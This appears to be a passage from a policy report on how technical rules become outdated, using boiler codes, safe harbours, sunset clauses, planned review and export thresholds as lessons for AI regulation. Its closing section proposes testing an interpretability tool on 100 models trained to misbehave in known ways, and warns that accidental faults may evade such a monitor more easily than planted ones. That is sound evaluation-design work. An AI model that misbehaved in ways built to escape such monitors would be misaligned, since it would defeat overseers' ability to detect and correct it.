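Here t is the wall thickness in millimetres, d the boiler's diameter in centimetres and n its working pressure in atmospheres. A boiler one metre across working at five atmospheres needed walls 10.2 millimetres thick. The British engineer William Fairbairn objected that the metal's quality mattered more than its thickness. British insurers, who covered about half the country's 100,000 boilers by the 1880s, concentrated on wear and charged more for old boilers. Fressoz credits the French rules with setting a minimum level of safety early, but notes that the inspectors who enforced them had far fewer resources than the British insurers.

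Boiler explosions killed 259 people in the United States in 1880, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. According to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, more than 2,000 boilers exploded over the next decade, and only about 100,000 were in service at the end of it. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts then adopted a short set of boiler rules, and other states wrote their own. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* reports that one campaigner for uniform laws recalled a boiler with 22 stamps.

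ASME published its first code in 1915, despite objections from manufacturers to its pressure limits. ASME could not enforce the code itself. In 1919 chief inspectors from several states formed the National Board to apply it uniformly. By the early 2000s, 49 states and every Canadian province had adopted at least part of the code, which had grown from 114 pages to more than 16,000, according to ASME.

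In 2000, accidents with boilers and other pressure vessels killed 14 people, Plumbing & Mechanical reports, and the leading cause was operator error or poor maintenance. *Pressure vessel safety*, an article from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, credits codes and standards for the improvement in safety. They probably deserve much of the credit, but steel also improved, insurers inspected boilers, and factories replaced steam engines with electric motors.

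Steamboat laws allow a comparison of vague and detailed rules. An 1838 federal law required inspectors to check that boilers were safe but didn't define "safe", while an 1852 law specified materials and a pressure test. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* found that only the second law sharply reduced explosions. It also found that boilers had been getting steadily safer all along, and that federal research on boilers may have helped more than either law.

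### Equivalence clauses

Under the boiler code, rulings called Code Cases allow equivalent materials and construction methods that the existing text does not cover. The committee set up a procedure for them within months of publishing the first edition. According to ASME's *Standards and Certification Chronology*, the code first covered nuclear power through Code Cases in 1956, seven years before it had a nuclear section. Reactor vessel manufacturers therefore did not have to wait for the new section.

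A Code Case is also open to any manufacturer once the committee approves it. This makes it more useful than a private exemption, like those American nuclear plants had to request one by one for newer fuel cladding.

But the people who know enough to judge a new product often work for its competitors. In 1971 an executive of McDonnell & Miller, which made devices that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, sat on the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the rule on such devices. The executive helped write a query to the subcommittee, and its chairman drafted a reply implying that a device made by a rival, Hydrolevel, was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used the reply against Hydrolevel. In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME liable under competition law.

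### Citing a standard in law

A legislature can avoid writing technical detail by requiring compliance with a standard that an expert body maintains. It then has to decide which edition to cite. If a law cites "the latest edition", a private society can change people's legal duties by publishing a new one, and some state courts have held that this unlawfully gives away legislative power. US federal agencies may cite only an edition they have approved, and need a new rule to adopt the next one. OSHA's rule on flammable liquids, for example, still cites the 1968 edition of the boiler code for pressure vessels, although ASME, which publishes the code, has kept it up to date.

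The expert body can also cause lock-in. Many states and cities adopt the National Fire Protection Association's electrical code as law. In 1980 the association considered allowing plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which failed by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel conduit makers. The makers of an existing AI test could pack a standards committee in the same way.

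### Guidance and safe harbours

A safe harbour protects firms that follow a stated practice without requiring anyone to follow it. OSHA's enforcement guidance creates one for employers when a regulation cites an outdated standard. If an employer follows a newer edition that protects workers at least as well, inspectors treat the departure from the cited edition as trivial and impose no fine. However, an employer who keeps to the 1968 edition still complies.

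Ohio's 2018 law, like some other states' laws, gives companies a defence in data-breach lawsuits if they follow a framework such as NIST's. When the framework changes, a company has one year to meet the new version or it loses the defence. The law can therefore follow future editions without making them compulsory. Courts seem to have had few chances to apply it, so its effect on security is unclear.

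Safe harbours become outdated if they depend on a particular technology. In 1992 Congress settled a dispute over home taping by letting people copy music, provided that the makers of digital recorders paid royalties. As *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts, lawmakers expected digital tape to become universal and left music on computer hard drives out of the definition. Within six years a court had ruled that an early MP3 player fell outside the law, so its maker owed no royalties. A commentary in Fortune (2026) proposes AI safe harbours for good-faith monitoring, incident disclosure and rapid repairs. These should last longer than a safe harbour for using a named classifier, though someone would have to decide what counts as good faith.

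### Expiry dates and compulsory reviews

An expiry date, or sunset clause, ends a rule unless lawmakers renew it. All of Idaho's administrative rules used to expire every year unless the legislature extended them, which was normally a formality. In 2019 the legislature adjourned without extending them. The governor dropped many old rules and reissued most of the rest as temporary rules so that the state could keep functioning. Expiry forced a review, but officials had only a few months to consider thousands of pages. A safety rule that lapsed during a political deadlock might not be reissued.

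Compulsory reviews are less drastic, and governments often promise them. Four successive American presidents, from Carter to Clinton, ordered agencies to re-examine their existing rules. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) investigated what came of such promises. They collected 32 federal initiatives, mostly on health, safety and the environment, from an earlier survey and from lawyers and officials.

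More than half failed the first check, which was whether the review had taken place and had dealt with the substance of the rules. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that agencies had kept any of them. Some other agencies had changed rules without gathering new evidence. The car safety agency had published studies of its rules' effects, but its staff could not recall anyone using them to change a rule.

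Only five of the 32 programmes both committed in advance to reconsidering a rule and organised the gathering of new evidence, a combination McCray and colleagues call planned adaptation. The five covered air quality, aircraft safety, medicines, and human and animal nutrition. The search was informal, so this proportion is not a reliable estimate of how many American programmes plan for revision.

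Air quality had the most developed review programme. Congress told the EPA to review its limits on six common pollutants every five years. The agency repeatedly missed the deadline and started several reviews only after opponents sued, but it completed reviews for all six, tightening some limits and relaxing others. For airborne particles, it changed what it measured as well as the limit. The first standard covered all suspended particles, the next only those under 10 micrometres across, and a later one those under 2.5, because studies had linked the smallest particles most strongly to illness.

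The reviews also gave people a reason to do research. Congress paid for a ten-year programme on particles, timed to inform the coming decisions. McCray and colleagues point out that people have little incentive to fund studies of a question the government considers settled. A scheduled review may therefore weaken the fourth step of the lock-in argument, which is that rules remove the reward for better methods.

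McCray and colleagues did not measure why such programmes are so rare, but they offer some conjectures. An agency may find it harder to enforce a rule that it could soon change, fear looking weak if it reverses itself, and have little money left to review old rules after writing new ones. Companies and campaigners also rarely press for reviews. In the main examples, the pressure came from outside the agency, usually from Congress. The EU leaves reviews of its Code of Practice to the AI Office, and the survey gives some reason to doubt that this will be enough.

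### When the measure itself stops working

Frequent updates do not help if the regulator keeps adjusting a measure that no longer works. Winter and Bullock's LawAI article gives the example of American controls on supercomputer exports. In 1991 the controls covered computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. Ordinary computers soon passed that speed, so the government raised the limit six times by the end of 2000, to 85,000 million.

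By then buyers could link many cheap, uncontrolled computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. No limit on the speed of a single machine could prevent this, but the government kept the measure until 2006. The rule failed for nearly seven years even though the regulator had updated it faster than almost any other rule in this report. Compute thresholds for AI could fail in the same way.

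Winter and Bullock recommend writing a rule's purpose into its text so that officials and courts can tell when the rule no longer serves it. They concede that there is little evidence on how well such clauses work. They also suggest faster procedures, such as rules that take effect before the public comments on them. The US Commerce Department issued such a rule in October 2023, a year after it restricted exports of AI chips to China, because Nvidia had designed new chips that fell just outside the limits.

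### Bans and licences

Another approach is to choose a form of rule that does less damage if outdated. *He on the Form of an AI Rule* (Solum, 2026) presents a paper in which Mingdong He argues that a rule's form matters more than its strictness. He calls a rule that prohibits conduct a "floor" and one that licenses people to act a "ceiling", and offers a six-part test for telling them apart. In the EU's AI Act, the banned practices count as floors and the system for approving products before sale as a ceiling. He thinks licensing is justified for medicines but not for frontier AI research.

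Bans and licences carry different risks of lock-in. Under a ban, anything the drafters failed to foresee is legal, including a better safety method, whereas a licence requires a company to get permission first, so old criteria can block a new method. But an outdated ban permits new dangers for the same reason. The form of a rule is also a poor guide to how strict it is, since a ban on training any model above a low compute threshold would restrict developers far more than an easily obtained licence.

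### The case for rigidity

All these devices make rules easier to change, which usually makes them easier to weaken as well as to improve. Anthropic could loosen its promise to pause when it wrote version 3.0 of its policy because nobody else had to agree. Companies lobby hardest where they have a realistic chance of changing a rule, as carmakers did with the agency that could postpone its own airbag deadline.

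Changing a rule also costs firms money, because they have to retrain staff, rewrite software and repeat tests. Reactor builders had to redesign half-built plants when rules changed. McCray and colleagues speculate that many companies would prefer a stable but poor rule to a better one that keeps changing.

Stable rules matter most for investments that take years to pay off. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer can spend $30 million on a safeguard that cuts its compliance costs by $10 million a year. If lawmakers have a 10% chance of dropping the rule each year, the rule lasts ten years on average and the safeguard saves $100 million. If the chance is 50%, the rule lasts two years on average and the safeguard saves $20 million, which is less than it cost.

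American wind power shows this effect. Congress let a tax credit for wind farms expire at the end of 1999, 2001 and 2003, and new installations fell by 73% to 93% in the year after each expiry. Some of the fall occurred because developers had rushed to finish before the deadline. The tax credit was a subsidy rather than a safety rule, but patents on car-emission controls also declined in the late 1970s, when Congress was giving carmakers more time to meet emission standards.

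Lawmakers can keep some of this stability by making a rule easier to tighten than to loosen. A 1987 law forbids the US Energy Department to weaken its efficiency standards for household appliances. In January 2001 the department required new central air conditioners to be 30% more efficient. The next administration tried to cut this to 20%, but a federal appeals court blocked the change in 2004. But such a law also preserves mistakes. It works best where standards can be ranked by a single number, and AI evaluations have no such number.

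### Judging an unfamiliar method

Equivalence clauses and one-way rules both require someone to decide whether a new method protects people at least as well as the old one. Writing a new framework does not remove that task, and the NRC will still face it when companies apply to license unfamiliar reactors under Part 53. The regulator needs to know what the old method was for and how well it worked. It also needs the developer's raw results, including failed trials, and staff able to run the tests themselves.

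Records from actual use matter as well. British insurers learned from inspections that old boilers were dangerous, which they could not have learned from the French thickness formula. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents separately from the agency that certifies aircraft. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after a dispute over its advice on faulty cargo doors. It has since made thousands of recommendations, and authorities have carried out over 80% of them, according to a figure cited by McCray and colleagues. In all five of their examples, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide on the rule.

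Suppose that an AI developer wants to replace a required behavioural test with a tool that reads a model's internal activity. The regulator could train 100 copies of a model to misbehave in known ways and run both methods on them. If the new tool caught all 100, the regulator could be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than about 3% of similar cases:

1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

It would also have to run the tool on harmless models, since a tool that always raised an alarm would otherwise score perfectly. Even then, a fault that engineers planted may be easier to find than one that arose by accident during training. A cautious regulator might accept the new tool but require the developer to also run the old test for a year, if that test is cheap enough.
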